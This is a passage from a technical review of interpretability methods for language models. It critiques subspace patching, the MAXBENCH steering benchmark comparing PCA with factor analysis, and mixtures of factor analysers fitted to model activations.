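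In the most sensitive layers, removing the subspace lowered the log-probability of the right word by more than 1, which divides its probability by at least 2.7. Performance did not collapse, so the model probably has other ways to reach the answer. Keeping only the subspace preserved nearly all the performance, except in the final layers.

They also tested whether the subspace has the same structure in different prompts. They took the difference between two objects in one prompt, rotated it to fit the subspace of another prompt and added it there. This shifted the prediction towards the intended object almost as well as a difference from the same prompt did. A random direction is unlikely to do this, and they also specified which word should become more likely.

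The comparison with random subspaces is a fairly easy test to pass. A random subspace of 800 dimensions in this model contains, on average, only 10% of the squared length of any given difference between activations. Patching a subspace that contains most of the variation will therefore move activations much further. A fairer comparison would use random directions from within the leading principal components, with a similar total variance.

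### Using targets to choose directions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, replaced PCA's covariance matrix with the *cross-covariance* between activations and targets:

C = (1/n) H^T Y

The rows of H are activations and the rows of Y are the corresponding targets. The singular value decomposition of C gives directions whose scores vary together with the targets. A direction unrelated to the targets contributes nothing to C, however large its variance. If the target in the four-coordinate example is the factor shared by the first three coordinates, C is proportional to (1, 1, 1, 0), so the fourth coordinate gets zero weight.

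If Y instead marks each example's class, column c of C is (n_c/n)(mu_c − mu) for centred activations. When the classes are equal in size, the method is the same as centroid PCA.

Tang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, with 12 examples per prompt. At layer 30, they kept enough directions to explain 98% of the squared cross-covariance, which took 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. They then patched activations from prompts with consistent examples into prompts with corrupted examples.

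| Part patched | Accuracy | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| The 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |
| The whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |

Prompts with consistent examples gave 66.0%. A separate test measured how often the answer followed a different relation when activations for that relation were patched in. The rate was 58.8% for the learned subspace, 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch.

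The effect is large and specific, but the subspace may contain more than the relation. If the targets only identified the relation, 34 relations could give at most 34 dimensions, so Y must also have distinguished something else, such as the answers. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, where the activation may already contain the answer. The consistent and corrupted prompts ask the same question, so transferring the answer would improve accuracy even without transferring the relation. Patching from a question about a different country would distinguish the two kinds of transfer, because the model would have to apply the relation again.

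Tang and colleagues' main comparison also leaves out the top 73 principal components, so we cannot tell how much the targets improved on PCA.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

A successful patch can still mislead researchers about how a model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can change the output by activating a dormant pathway, even though the original feature has no effect on the output.

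Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length one. Activations differ along a when the concept differs, but later layers ignore a. Later layers do respond to b, but its value is the same in every ordinary text. Patching along a has no effect on the output, and patching along b changes nothing because the two texts agree there. Now take the direction halfway between them, u = (a + b)/√2. If the two texts differ by δ along a, patching along u adds

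u u^T (δa) = (δ/2)(a + b)

The patch moves the activation by δ/2 along b, and the output changes. This makes it look as if the model uses u to represent the concept, but the patch has created a value along b that never occurs in ordinary text.

Methods that search for directions with a strong effect on the output, such as a learned rotation, could find u. PCA is less likely to find it, because a direction with no variance contributes nothing to the covariance matrix. PCA would return a here, and patching a would correctly have no effect. However, PCA can still mix directions that do vary, and patching only some of its components can produce combinations that never occur in real text.

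Makelov and colleagues explore what further evidence would support a patched subspace, and they do not conclude that subspace patching is useless. In the example, replacing the whole activation is a good check because it leaves the output unchanged, while patching u changes it. Another check is to patch everything except u. If the output depends linearly on the activation, the effects of the two parts add up to the effect of the whole, so here this patch would change the output by the same amount as patching u, but in the opposite direction.

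Tang and colleagues cite this problem as a reason for their controls, and their results do not resemble the example. Replacing the whole activation worked best, and patching everything outside the subspace had no effect on accuracy. Accuracy is not a linear measure, so these results do not completely rule out a dormant pathway, but such a pathway would have to cancel a real effect elsewhere almost exactly.

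### Large features and useful features

Lampinen and colleagues argue that simple features account for more of the variance in activations than complex ones that a network uses just as much. PCA can therefore misrepresent the network's computation even when it describes the activations accurately.

Suppose a model represents a simple feature f and a complex feature g, both with variance 1, along perpendicular directions:

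x = mu + 3f a + g b

The simple feature f accounts for 90% of the variance and the complex feature g for 10%. Later layers can compensate by computing a/3 + b, which equals f + g. Both features then matter equally to the output, but PCA with k = 1 keeps only f.

Using targets doesn't always solve this problem. If the targets are f and g themselves, the cross-covariance has singular values of 3 and 1, so f again accounts for 90% of the sum of squares. The 98% threshold that Tang and colleagues used would keep both directions, but a 90% threshold would keep only f. A linear probe corrects for the size of each feature and gives the directions weights of 1/3 and 1. Tang and colleagues describe the two approaches as equivalent, which is true if activations vary equally in every direction but not in general.

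Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours linear, high-variance patterns and may miss others that matter for the task. They reply that interventions confirmed the importance of the subspace they found, but this provides little evidence about what PCA left out. Performance dropped only partially when the subspace was removed, as one would expect if some useful features lie outside it.

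A practical remedy is to use PCA to propose more components than necessary, then rank them by the effect of intervening on each one. The effect of moving an activation by one standard deviation along component j is √λ_j × w^T u_j, the quantity from the start of this section, or an approximation to it if later layers are not linear. The masks in *MIB* similarly keep components that make patches succeed, regardless of their variance.

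### The missing tests of factor analysis

Neither *AxBench* nor *MIB* includes factor analysis with a single model in its main comparisons, and the three studies of in-context learning do not use it either. PCA's scores in this section therefore have no matching factor analysis scores.

A patching test would need one extra decision. We could patch the span of the loadings with an ordinary projection, as for PCA, or replace the estimated factors:

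x_new = x + L(E[z'] − E[z])

If two activations in the four-coordinate example differ by (2, 2, 2, 1), the projection changes the activation by (2, 2, 2, 0), while replacing the factors changes it by only (1.71, 1.71, 1.71, 0). If the noise differs between coordinates, the lengths of the two changes can also differ for reasons unrelated to how well the subspace captures the concept. The projection is better for comparing factor analysis with PCA because it tests only the subspace.

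## Sampling from the subspace to see what the model writes

Patching tests a subspace only with activations from real texts. We can make a stronger prediction about a subspace that holds the concept ANIMALS. Any point in it that is not too far from the centre should make the model write about an animal, and different points should give different animals. Appapogu and colleagues built *MAXBENCH* on this prediction and used it to compare PCA with factor analysis. *Localizing and Evaluating Multinomial Concepts with Affine Subspaces* outlines the same approach only for affine subspaces and measures their precision and recall.

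### Sentences, splits and methods

The benchmark covers six concepts. The values of ANIMALS, COUNTRIES, PLANTS and VEHICLES fall into categories, such as mammals and reptiles for ANIMALS, while the values of DAYS and YEARS have an order. GPT-5 wrote sentences that each end with the name of a value, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt." Appapogu and colleagues removed the name before collecting activations from one layer in each of four instruction-tuned models: layer 17 of Gemma-3-1B, layer 53 of Gemma-3-27B, layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 27 of Qwen-3.5-4B.

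These activations are useful only if the model can predict the missing word. For ANIMALS, the right name was the most likely next word in 47% of sentences for Gemma-3-1B, 69% for Llama, 74% for Qwen and 82% for Gemma-3-27B. It was among the five most likely words in 71% to 94% of sentences, depending on the model.

A list of 30 animals leaves out most animals, so a good method should find a subspace that also works for the missing ones. To test this, Appapogu and colleagues fitted each subspace to ten incomplete versions of the data. For concepts with categories, five versions left out a whole category and five left out individual values from across the categories. For DAYS and YEARS, the versions left out some days or years.

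They compared ten methods. Five produce an affine subspace centred on the mean activation: PCA, factor analysis, pairwise difference in means, a linear probe, and a *Schatten probe*, which is a linear probe with a penalty that favours low-rank weights. Two find a single direction: difference in means and *ReFT-r1*, which learns a direction from responses with and without the concept. The other three are sparse autoencoders, spline fitting (for ordered concepts) and the mixture of factor analysers from Shafran and colleagues, which divides general text into thousands of regions with a small subspace in each. For methods that have a rank, they tried 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

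### From a random point to a sentence

Each test of a subspace runs as follows:

1. Draw a list z of k random numbers from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ².
2. Compute the point s = b + Lz.
3. Give the model an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with the concept.
4. While the model answers, replace its activation h at the chosen layer with h' = (1 − α)h + αs.
5. Reduce α exponentially as the answer gets longer, so that the model can finish its sentence normally.

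Appapogu and colleagues took ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard set of 805, and used five to choose α and the other five for the test. They sampled 30 random points for each test instruction, giving 150 answers per subspace.

Substituting s into the formula for h' shows what each part does:

h' = (1 − α)h + αb + αLz

For a given α, the term αb is the same for every point and should push every answer towards animals in general. The term αLz differs from point to point and should determine which animal appears.

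Researchers who steer with a single direction usually add it to the activation, h' = h + αs, without shrinking h. Appapogu and colleagues tried this for the single-direction methods, but the answers were often limited to a few animals, so they used the replacement formula for every method.

An affine subspace has no boundary, so Appapogu and colleagues had to choose how far from b to sample. They measured the lengths of the model's last-token activations on all 805 instructions and called the shortest r_min and the longest r_max. For each method and rank, they tried ten values of σ, spaced logarithmically from r_min to r_max, and drew 500 points with each. They chose the σ that gave the most points with lengths between r_min and r_max, or the largest such σ if several tied.

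This range of candidates looks too high for the larger ranks. A point's distance from b is typically σ√k, or 4σ at rank 16, so even the smallest candidate puts a typical point four times r_min away from b. If the longest activation were only twice as long as the shortest, almost no points would have an acceptable length. All ten candidates could then tie at zero, and the tie-breaking rule would pick the largest. A small α would only partly compensate, because it also weakens the push from the offset. Appapogu and colleagues do not report the values of σ they used, so we cannot tell whether this happened.

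The rule also checks only a point's length, and a point of typical length can still combine coordinates in a way that never occurs in real text.

### Four scores from 0 to 2

The language model Qwen-3.6-27B rated each answer for concept, fluency and instruction-following, as in *AxBench* (Wu et al.). For ANIMALS, an answer about wolves that hunt gets a concept score of 2, and an answer about a team called the Wolves gets 1. The judge's instructions are lenient for some concepts. Words such as *road* and *traffic* get full marks for VEHICLES, as does *international* for COUNTRIES. When rating instruction-following, the judge ignores factual errors and accepts anything that could plausibly be the start of a response.

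The fourth score, *diversity*, measures how much of the concept the 150 answers cover. It uses *entropy*,

H = −Σ p log p

where p is each animal's share of all animal mentions. Entropy is zero if only one animal ever appears and highest if all appear equally often. Appapogu and colleagues divide it by log 150 for open-ended concepts such as ANIMALS. They compute a second entropy for the categories, with an extra category for anything that doesn't fit, such as dragons, and divide it by its own maximum. The diversity score is the sum of the two.

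If the answers mention each of the 30 animals in the dataset equally often, the score for individual animals is log 30 / log 150 = 0.68. The six categories are equally common and the extra one is empty, so the category score is log 6 / log 7 = 0.92. The two scores add up to a diversity of 1.60. If every answer mentioned a lion, diversity would be zero. DAYS and YEARS have no categories, so their diversity is twice the score for individual values.

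The *MAXBENCH* score is the harmonic mean of the four scores. Scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 have a harmonic mean of 1.14, compared with an ordinary average of 1.63.

Diversity describes a whole set of answers, so the other three scores have to be averaged over the set before the four can be combined. As a result, the combined score penalizes bad answers less than it appears to. Suppose half the answers are perfect and the other half are fluent and relevant but mention no animal. Taking the harmonic mean of the three ratings within each answer and then averaging gives 1. *MAXBENCH* averages first, which gives concept, fluency and instruction scores of 1, 2 and 2, and the harmonic mean of these with a diversity of 1.5 is 1.5.

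Appapogu and colleagues also report the three-part score from *AxBench*. Their figures fit only if they combined the three ratings for each answer before averaging across answers. For example, factor analysis in Gemma-3-1B has average ratings of 1.64, 1.86 and 1.41. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1.62, but the reported score is 1.19.

### The scores

The table shows the mean *MAXBENCH* score over all six concepts, followed by the standard deviation. For each concept, Appapogu and colleagues used the rank with the best score.

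| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.25 | 1.23 ± 0.45 | 1.25 ± 0.29 |
| PCA | 1.58 ± 0.11 | 1.44 ± 0.28 | 1.18 ± 0.48 | 1.24 ± 0.30 |
| Pairwise difference in means | 1.59 ± 0.11 | 1.45 ± 0.24 | 1.22 ± 0.47 | 1.26 ± 0.29 |
| Schatten probe | 1.56 ± 0.12 | 1.38 ± 0.31 | 1.21 ± 0.45 | 1.22 ± 0.32 |
| Linear probe | 1.54 ± 0.13 | 1.35 ± 0.33 | 1.17 ± 0.50 | 1.24 ± 0.30 |
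| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.40 ± 0.17 | 0.92 ± 0.64 | 0.84 ± 0.44 | 1.30 ± 0.20 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.99 ± 0.24 | 1.25 ± 0.19 | 1.12 ± 0.32 | 0.89 ± 0.31 |
| Single direction, difference in means | 1.04 ± 0.16 | 1.14 ± 0.22 | 1.10 ± 0.33 | 0.74 ± 0.35 |
| Single direction, ReFT-r1 | 0.68 ± 0.33 | 1.02 ± 0.24 | 0.78 ± 0.42 | 0.60 ± 0.36 |
| Random points around the mean | 1.39 ± 0.29 | 0.63 ± 0.51 | 0.32 ± 0.24 | 0.31 ± 0.21 |
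| Prompting | 0.98 ± 0.32 | 1.75 ± 0.08 | 1.71 ± 0.10 | 1.61 ± 0.10 |

The largest gap between PCA and factor analysis is 0.05, in Llama, where the standard deviations are nine times as large. But these standard deviations are a poor guide to whether the gap is real. On DAYS alone, the standard deviation for either method was only 0.01 to 0.03, so most of the overall spread probably comes from some concepts being harder than others. Both methods were tested on the same concepts, so that variation cancels when we compare them. On DAYS in Gemma-3-27B, factor analysis scored 1.84 and PCA 1.79, each with a standard deviation of 0.01.

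Factor analysis matched or slightly outperformed PCA in all four models, so it may have a small real advantage, but the individual scores suggest another explanation.

| Model | Concept, FA | Concept, PCA | Fluency, FA | Fluency, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 1.94 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.79 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 1.75 |

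In three of the models, factor analysis produced more mentions of the concept than principal component analysis did, but less fluent text. A stronger intervention would have the same effect even with an identical subspace. Comparing the two methods at several fixed strengths would show whether text produced with factor analysis mentions the concept more for the same loss of fluency.

Because every value has 100 sentences, pairwise difference in means finds the same directions as centroid PCA and ignores how sentences about the same animal differ. It beat ordinary PCA by 0.01 to 0.04, so within-class variation did ordinary PCA little harm here.

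All of these scores depend on the same five test instructions, so the standard deviations show how much the results vary between concepts and between versions of the data, but not how much they would vary with other instructions. Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge that language model judges do not always agree with people.

### Prompting

The prompting baseline uses a prompt with three example answers and an instruction to make the concept the central subject of the answer. This worked badly on Gemma-3-1B, with an average concept score of 0.67. The three larger models nearly always complied, with concept scores of 1.95 to 1.99, and prompting beat every other method on the overall score.

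Prompting's advantage is larger if we require individual answers to be good. On the three-part score, prompting got 1.70 in Llama and 1.38 in Qwen, compared with 0.82 and 0.70 for factor analysis and 0.77 and 0.67 for PCA. Many answers steered with the factor analysis and PCA subspaces must have failed on at least one of the three ratings.

Steering did better than prompting on one measure, category diversity. In the larger models, prompting produced the greatest variety of individual items, such as animals or countries, but they came from fewer categories. Its category diversity was 0.62 to 0.67, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for factor analysis and 0.71 to 0.79 for PCA. Some of this difference may come from the extra category for things that don't fit elsewhere, because mentioning dragons as well as mammals and birds raises the score.

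A good prompt is therefore better for making a capable model write about animals. The benchmark is more useful for testing whether a subspace represents the concept.

### How much of the effect comes from the offset

Appapogu and colleagues also tested each affine method with b = 0 to separate the effect of the offset from that of the directions. The versions with an offset did better in all four models. This makes sense for PCA and factor analysis, because centring puts what all animal sentences share into the offset. Without the offset, a sampled point could shift the activation from lion towards frog, but it wouldn't push the answer towards animals in general.

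The offset probably also encodes that a noun comes next, because every activation it averages comes from a point where the model is about to name something, often after a phrase such as "is called a". This would help the model produce an animal's name even if the subspace describes animals poorly.

The missing offset also makes the single-direction methods look weaker than they are. Appapogu and colleagues say they multiply the difference in means by a random number with mean zero, so about half of the points lie in the opposite direction, away from animals. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem, because about half of the random coefficients are negative, while their features are never negative in normal use. The low scores for these methods are therefore weak evidence that a concept with many values needs several dimensions. A one-dimensional PCA subspace with an offset would be a better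 comparison.

In the *isotropic baseline* (random points around the mean in the table), Appapogu and colleagues keep the offset but sample in all d dimensions instead of a fitted subspace. It scored 1.39 in Gemma-3-1B, only about 0.2 below the best methods. They suggest that finding the centre may matter at least as much as finding the directions, and that this gives some indirect support to the idea of concepts as prototypes. The baseline scored between 0.31 and 0.63 in the other three models, which they take as a sign that the directions matter too.

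The low scores could also come from the choice of σ, which the paper does not state for this baseline. A Gaussian sample in d dimensions typically lies σ√d from the mean. That distance is 64σ in the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B but 4σ in a subspace of rank 16, so the baseline would need a σ sixteen times smaller to sample at the same distance. If σ came from the usual candidates, a typical point would be at least 64 times r_min from the mean, far outside the range of real activations.

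The individual scores partly fit this explanation. The baseline's fluency was only 0.64 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen, so most of the text was close to gibberish, as we would expect from points that are much too far away. In Gemma-3-27B the text was fairly fluent (1.62) but rarely mentioned the concept (0.36), which could happen if the search for α produced a weak intervention. But in Gemma-3-1B both scores were good (1.80 for fluency and 1.12 for the concept), so σ was probably reasonable there.

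Two further controls would give a clearer answer. The first would set s to the mean every time. The second would sample s from a random k-dimensional subspace through the mean, at the same distance from the mean as the PCA samples. If either control scored nearly as well as PCA, the fitted directions would be contributing very little.

Appapogu and colleagues also tried subspaces based on each model's input embeddings of the names alone. These scored 1.15 in both Gemma models, 0.43 in Llama and 1.00 in Qwen, well below the subspaces from later layers. The later activations therefore contain useful information beyond the word's identity.

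### The flat curves over rank

The affine methods' scores changed little between rank 1 and rank 16, improving slightly for some concepts. Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a few dimensions provide most of the benefit if the offset is right.

One dimension gave almost the same score as sixteen. This is surprising if the directions determine which animal appears, because many of the 30 animals would project to nearly the same point on a single line through the mean. Some of the diversity may have other sources. If an activation encodes only "some animal", the rest of the model may produce a different animal for each instruction, and a small random change to the activation may change which of several likely animals appears. Using the mean alone as s would also test this.

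Treating all k directions equally could hide a benefit from higher ranks. Suppose the data have a variance of 100 along the first principal component and 1 along the sixteenth. The benchmark samples equally far along both, so relative to the data's spread, it moves ten times farther along the sixteenth than along the first. Points that look less like real activations may then cancel any gain from the extra directions.

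The flat curves also make the benchmark a poor way to choose k.

### Days on a curve

Activations for the days of the week tend to form a circle, so a curve might represent them better than a flat subspace. *Spline fitting* computes the average activation for each day, projects these averages into a low-dimensional subspace with PCA, and draws a smooth curve through them in calendar order, joining Sunday to Monday. Appapogu and colleagues sampled points evenly along this curve, so each day got an equal share of the samples.

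They tested the spline both with all seven days and with some days missing, as they did the other methods. The table gives *MAXBENCH* scores for DAYS in the three larger models.

| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Factor analysis | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| PCA | 1.79 | 1.78 | 1.70 |
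| Pairwise difference in means | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

When the spline had all seven days, it was the best method on DAYS in only one of these three models, Gemma-3-27B. It scored below all the affine methods in Llama and about level with them in Qwen, though Appapogu and colleagues describe it as the best method overall in this setting. With some days missing, it tied with factor analysis in Gemma-3-27B and did worse in the other two.

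A flat subspace may do well here because, in the earlier experiments by Engels and colleagues, the model's answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle and much less on the distance from its centre. A point halfway to the centre would then still produce a day, so sampling only on the curve would gain little. DAYS is also the easiest concept to cover completely because it has seven known values, and scores near 1.8 leave little room for improvement. In Gemma-3-1B, PCA and factor analysis both scored 1.80, while prompting scored only 0.86.

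### Random nouns

As a control, Appapogu and colleagues made a dataset of unrelated nouns, including *king*, *rain*, *door* and *bread*, and applied the same methods. They expected low scores that would rise with rank, because unrelated words should need more dimensions.

The real concepts scored above the random nouns in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, but some scored below them in Gemma-3-27B and, for some methods, in Qwen-3.5-4B. The paper suggests that the subspaces may have the wrong shape for these concepts, or that the methods may have failed to find the right subspaces in these models.

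Success may also be easier with the random nouns, because the list includes everyday words such as *book*, *city* and *computer*, which could turn up in an ordinary answer without any steering. It also contains *bird*, *bus* and *train*, so it overlaps with ANIMALS and VEHICLES. Appapogu and colleagues print the judge's instructions for the six concepts but not for the random nouns, so it is unclear what counted as a success for the nouns. Scoring unsteered answers the same way would show how often the listed nouns appear by chance.

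A high score, such as 1.4 for ANIMALS, is good evidence of a shared structure only if a control list of unrelated words scores much lower in the same model.

### Animals that were not in the data

Appapogu and colleagues also counted how often the answers named something not in the data. Each cell below gives the count for factor analysis, then the count for PCA.

| Model | Animals | Countries | Plants | Vehicles |
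|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 72 / 64 | 26 / 26 | 62 / 56 | 76 / 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 34 / 34 | 12 / 33 | 34 / 26 | 22 / 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 / 25 | 11 / 21 | 16 / 9 | 29 / 18 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 32 / 31 | 14 / 15 | 27 / 24 | 40 / 22 |

Factor analysis produced far more new vehicles in three models, while PCA produced more new countries in Gemma-3-27B and Llama. Most standard deviations are between 3 and 10, so the larger gaps are unlikely to be chance variation between versions of the data. In Gemma-3-27B, sparse autoencoders produced the most new instances for every concept, with 57 animals, 51 countries, 46 plants and 56 vehicles, although Appapogu and colleagues highlight factor analysis and the mixture of factor analysers as producing the largest counts.

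These counts show that the methods do more than reproduce the words in the data, but they do not show that the new animals lie in the fitted subspace. A model can already name thousands of animals and may produce any of those names once something pushes it towards the concept. The published counts do not cover prompting or the isotropic baseline, which would show how many new names appear without a fitted subspace.

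The definition of "new" also varies. In the main text, an animal is new if it was missing from the version of the data used for fitting, so a frog would count when amphibians were left out. In the appendix, it is new only if it was missing from the whole dataset. A stricter test of generalisation would count only animals from the held-out category, such as reptiles when the subspace was fitted without any. The ten versions of the data make this possible, but Appapogu and colleagues report averages over all of them.

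### What similar scores mean for factor analysis

Factor analysis differs from PCA mainly in how it treats noise, and *MAXBENCH* uses little of that treatment. It leaves out the noise term e and replaces the factors' variance of 1 with σ², which comes from the lengths of activations on unrelated instructions. Psi affects the result only through its influence on L during fitting. The benchmark likewise discards PCA's eigenvalues. It therefore compares the two subspaces and does not test which model describes the activations better.

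Even for subspaces, the two methods may differ in how they sample as well as in which subspace they use. Appapogu and colleagues require the columns of L to be perpendicular unit vectors, but their description of factor analysis does not mention converting the loadings to that form. With one factor, leaving the loadings unconverted would change only the scale. With two perpendicular loadings of length 3 and 1, the sampled points would have nine times as much variance along the first as along the second, whereas PCA's points would vary equally along both components. Longer loadings could also make the intervention stronger, which would fit the higher concept scores and lower fluency. The published code should show whether the loadings were converted.

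The scores may be similar because the subspaces are almost the same, which could result from either nearly equal noise or the fitting routine's starting point. Alternatively, the subspaces may differ and the benchmark may be insensitive to the difference, as the flat curves over rank suggest. The unequal counts of new vehicles hint at a difference, but Appapogu and colleagues chose the best rank separately for each method, so the two counts may come from subspaces of different sizes.

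Measuring the principal angles between the two subspaces at the same rank would distinguish these explanations without new text or a judge. The comparison would also be worth repeating at other layers. Appapogu and colleagues tested only one layer per model, partly because they needed layers with a published sparse autoencoder. At some layers, the amount of noise may vary much more from coordinate to coordinate, and factor analysis could improve more on PCA there.

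## Mixtures of factor analysers for clustered and curved concepts

PCA and factor analysis describe a set of activations with one centre and one set of directions. This takes more dimensions than necessary when the activations form clusters that vary in different ways. Suppose sentences about mammals differ mainly in the animal's size, sentences about reptiles differ mainly in how venomous it is, and the model represents these two properties along perpendicular directions. A single subspace may need three dimensions, one each for size, venom and the difference between the two centres, while a subspace fitted to either cluster needs only one.

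*One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in image models, a single subspace for image patches needed about 940 directions. When the patches were divided into 128 regions and a separate subspace was fitted to each, the median was about 312 directions per region.

Curves cause a different problem. A plane can contain the whole circle of weekdays, but a Gaussian on that plane is densest in the middle, where there are no days. We could cover the circle with short straight pieces instead. If points are spread evenly around a circle, one line through the centre leaves half their variance unexplained. Eight lines, each fitted to an eighth of the circle, leave only 0.05% unexplained. *Deep Mixtures of Factor Analysers* (2012) describes this use of local linear pieces to approximate a curved surface.

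### The model and its responsibilities

A *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA) consists of many factor analysis models, each covering one region of activation space. Region j has its own centre mu_j, loading matrix L_j and weight pi_j, which is the share of activations that belong to it. An activation from region j is

x = mu_j + L_j z + e

and the density over all regions is

p(x) = Σ_j pi_j N(x; mu_j, L_j L_j^T + Psi)

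where N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. Shafran and colleagues, who applied MFA to language models, use the same noise covariance Psi in every region. Other versions give each region its own. If the noise within each region is also equal in all coordinates, the model becomes a mixture of probabilistic PCAs, as *Generalizing Robot Imitation Learning with Invariant Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2018) points out. Sharing Psi has a practical advantage: a region with very few activations cannot shrink its own noise towards zero to get an unlimited likelihood.

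We don't observe which region an activation came from, but Bayes' rule gives the probability of each. This probability is the region's *responsibility* for the activation:

R_j(x) = pi_j N(x; mu_j, L_j L_j^T + Psi) / p(x)

Take two equally common regions in two dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.25 in both coordinates:

| Region | Centre | Loading | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | diag(4.25, 0.25) |
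| 2 | (5, 3) | (0, 2) | diag(0.25, 4.25) |

The activation (3.5, 3) is 2.5 from the first centre and only 1.5 from the second. But region 1 varies widely in the horizontal direction and region 2 hardly does. The exponents of the two Gaussians are −½ × 2.5²/4.25 = −0.74 and −½ × 1.5²/0.25 = −4.5. The determinants are equal, so

R_1 = e^(−0.74) / (e^(−0.74) + e^(−4.5)) = 0.98

Region 1 is the much better explanation, although its centre is further away.

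Within region 1, the usual posterior formula for factor analysis gives a factor of 1.18. The activation is therefore approximately

(1, 3) + 1.18 × (2, 0) = (3.35, 3)

The first term identifies the region and the second gives the offset within it. The full reconstruction is the average over all regions, weighted by their responsibilities. With thousands of coordinates, the exponents usually differ by far more than in this example, so one region tends to get nearly all the responsibility.

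### Training on 100 million activations

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from The Pile, a large public dataset of general text. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, about a third and two-thirds of the way through each model. For each layer, they trained three mixtures, with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, all of rank 10, on 100 million activations.

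The initial centres came from running *k-means* on a sample of 4 million activations. K-means alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its activations. Initially, the weights were equal, the loadings were random and Psi was the identity matrix. Gradient descent on small batches then adjusted all the parameters together to maximise the likelihood.

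Gradient descent relies on the responsibilities just as EM does, because

∇ log p(x) = Σ_j R_j(x) ∇ log [pi_j N(x; mu_j, L_j L_j^T + Psi)]

Each activation therefore changes a region's centre and loadings in proportion to that region's responsibility for it. In EM, the responsibilities would weight the regressions in the M-step.

The result also depends on the initial centres. Training converged in 28,008 steps when k-means chose them. Starting from randomly chosen activations took 26,136 steps but ended at a lower likelihood. Starting from completely random centres took 38,880 steps and often led to poor solutions in which the centres stayed close together.

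The largest mixture for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters, and its regions average about 3,100 activations each. That is close to the sample size in the earlier example of pure noise with 4,096 coordinates. In a region of average size, the fit would detect a direction only if its extra variance were more than about 1.1 times the noise variance. The fit may therefore estimate the ten directions of a small region poorly, even with 100 million activations overall.

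### Broad and narrow regions

GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of the regions, using 25 passages with a high likelihood under each. Narrow regions covered a specific word or pattern, such as the word *in* in various contexts, while broad ones covered a theme, such as films or emotions. GPT-5-mini also labelled the loadings as semantic or syntactic by comparing passages at the two ends of each.

Narrow regions had more syntactic loadings, and broad regions had more semantic ones. Adding regions made more of them narrow, especially in Gemma, but most of Llama's regions stayed broad even when there were 32,000 of them. Adding regions also increased the proportion of semantic loadings.

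The labels for regions are more reliable than those for loadings. On 29 regions, GPT-5-mini and three people agreed perfectly. On 58 loadings, the average agreement between people was only 0.29 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between GPT-5-mini and people was somewhat higher, at 0.44, but semantic and syntactic loadings are evidently hard to tell apart.

A concept can also extend over several regions. Emotions, for example, had separate regions for themes such as happiness and surprise. To measure how common this is, Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the mixtures with 8,000 regions and compared each with the three regions whose centres were closest. At least one of the three shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Distance between centres is a useful but imperfect clue to which regions belong together.

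### How well a region and an offset describe an activation

MFA describes an activation with two vectors, mu_j and L_j z, while a sparse autoencoder may need dozens of features. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each description people could interpret, weighting every vector by its length. The average was 96% for MFA and 29% for sparse autoencoders, based on 50 activations for each method.

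The two scores use different standards, though. For an MFA offset, people compared the activation with the ten nearest and ten furthest activations in the region, and checked whether the nearest ones shared a concept. For an autoencoder feature, a language model checked whether a published description fitted the context. The weighting probably also favours MFA, because a centre includes whatever all activations have in common and so can be a very long vector.

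Reconstruction error gives a less one-sided comparison. The table shows the mean squared error per coordinate on Wikipedia text, with 32,000 regions for MFA and k-means. K-means reconstructs each activation as its nearest centre.

| Model and layer | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
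| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that autoencoders had the lower error in every setting, but in their figures the autoencoders had the higher error for two of the four layers. The result for Llama's layer 8 is suspicious because even k-means beat the autoencoder by a wide margin. A difference in how the two methods scale activations could explain this result.

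MFA's error is about 70% to 80% of the k-means error in most of these comparisons, so ten directions per region explain only a fifth to a third of the variation that the centres leave unexplained. The rest lies outside the fitted subspaces, so regions of real activations are much less flat than the circle's eight arcs.

### Moving to a region and moving within it

The two parts of the description lead to two kinds of steering. The first moves an activation part of the way towards a region's centre:

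x_new = (1 − α)x + α mu_j

The second adds a displacement along the region's loadings, where v is a list of k numbers:

x_new = x + L_j v

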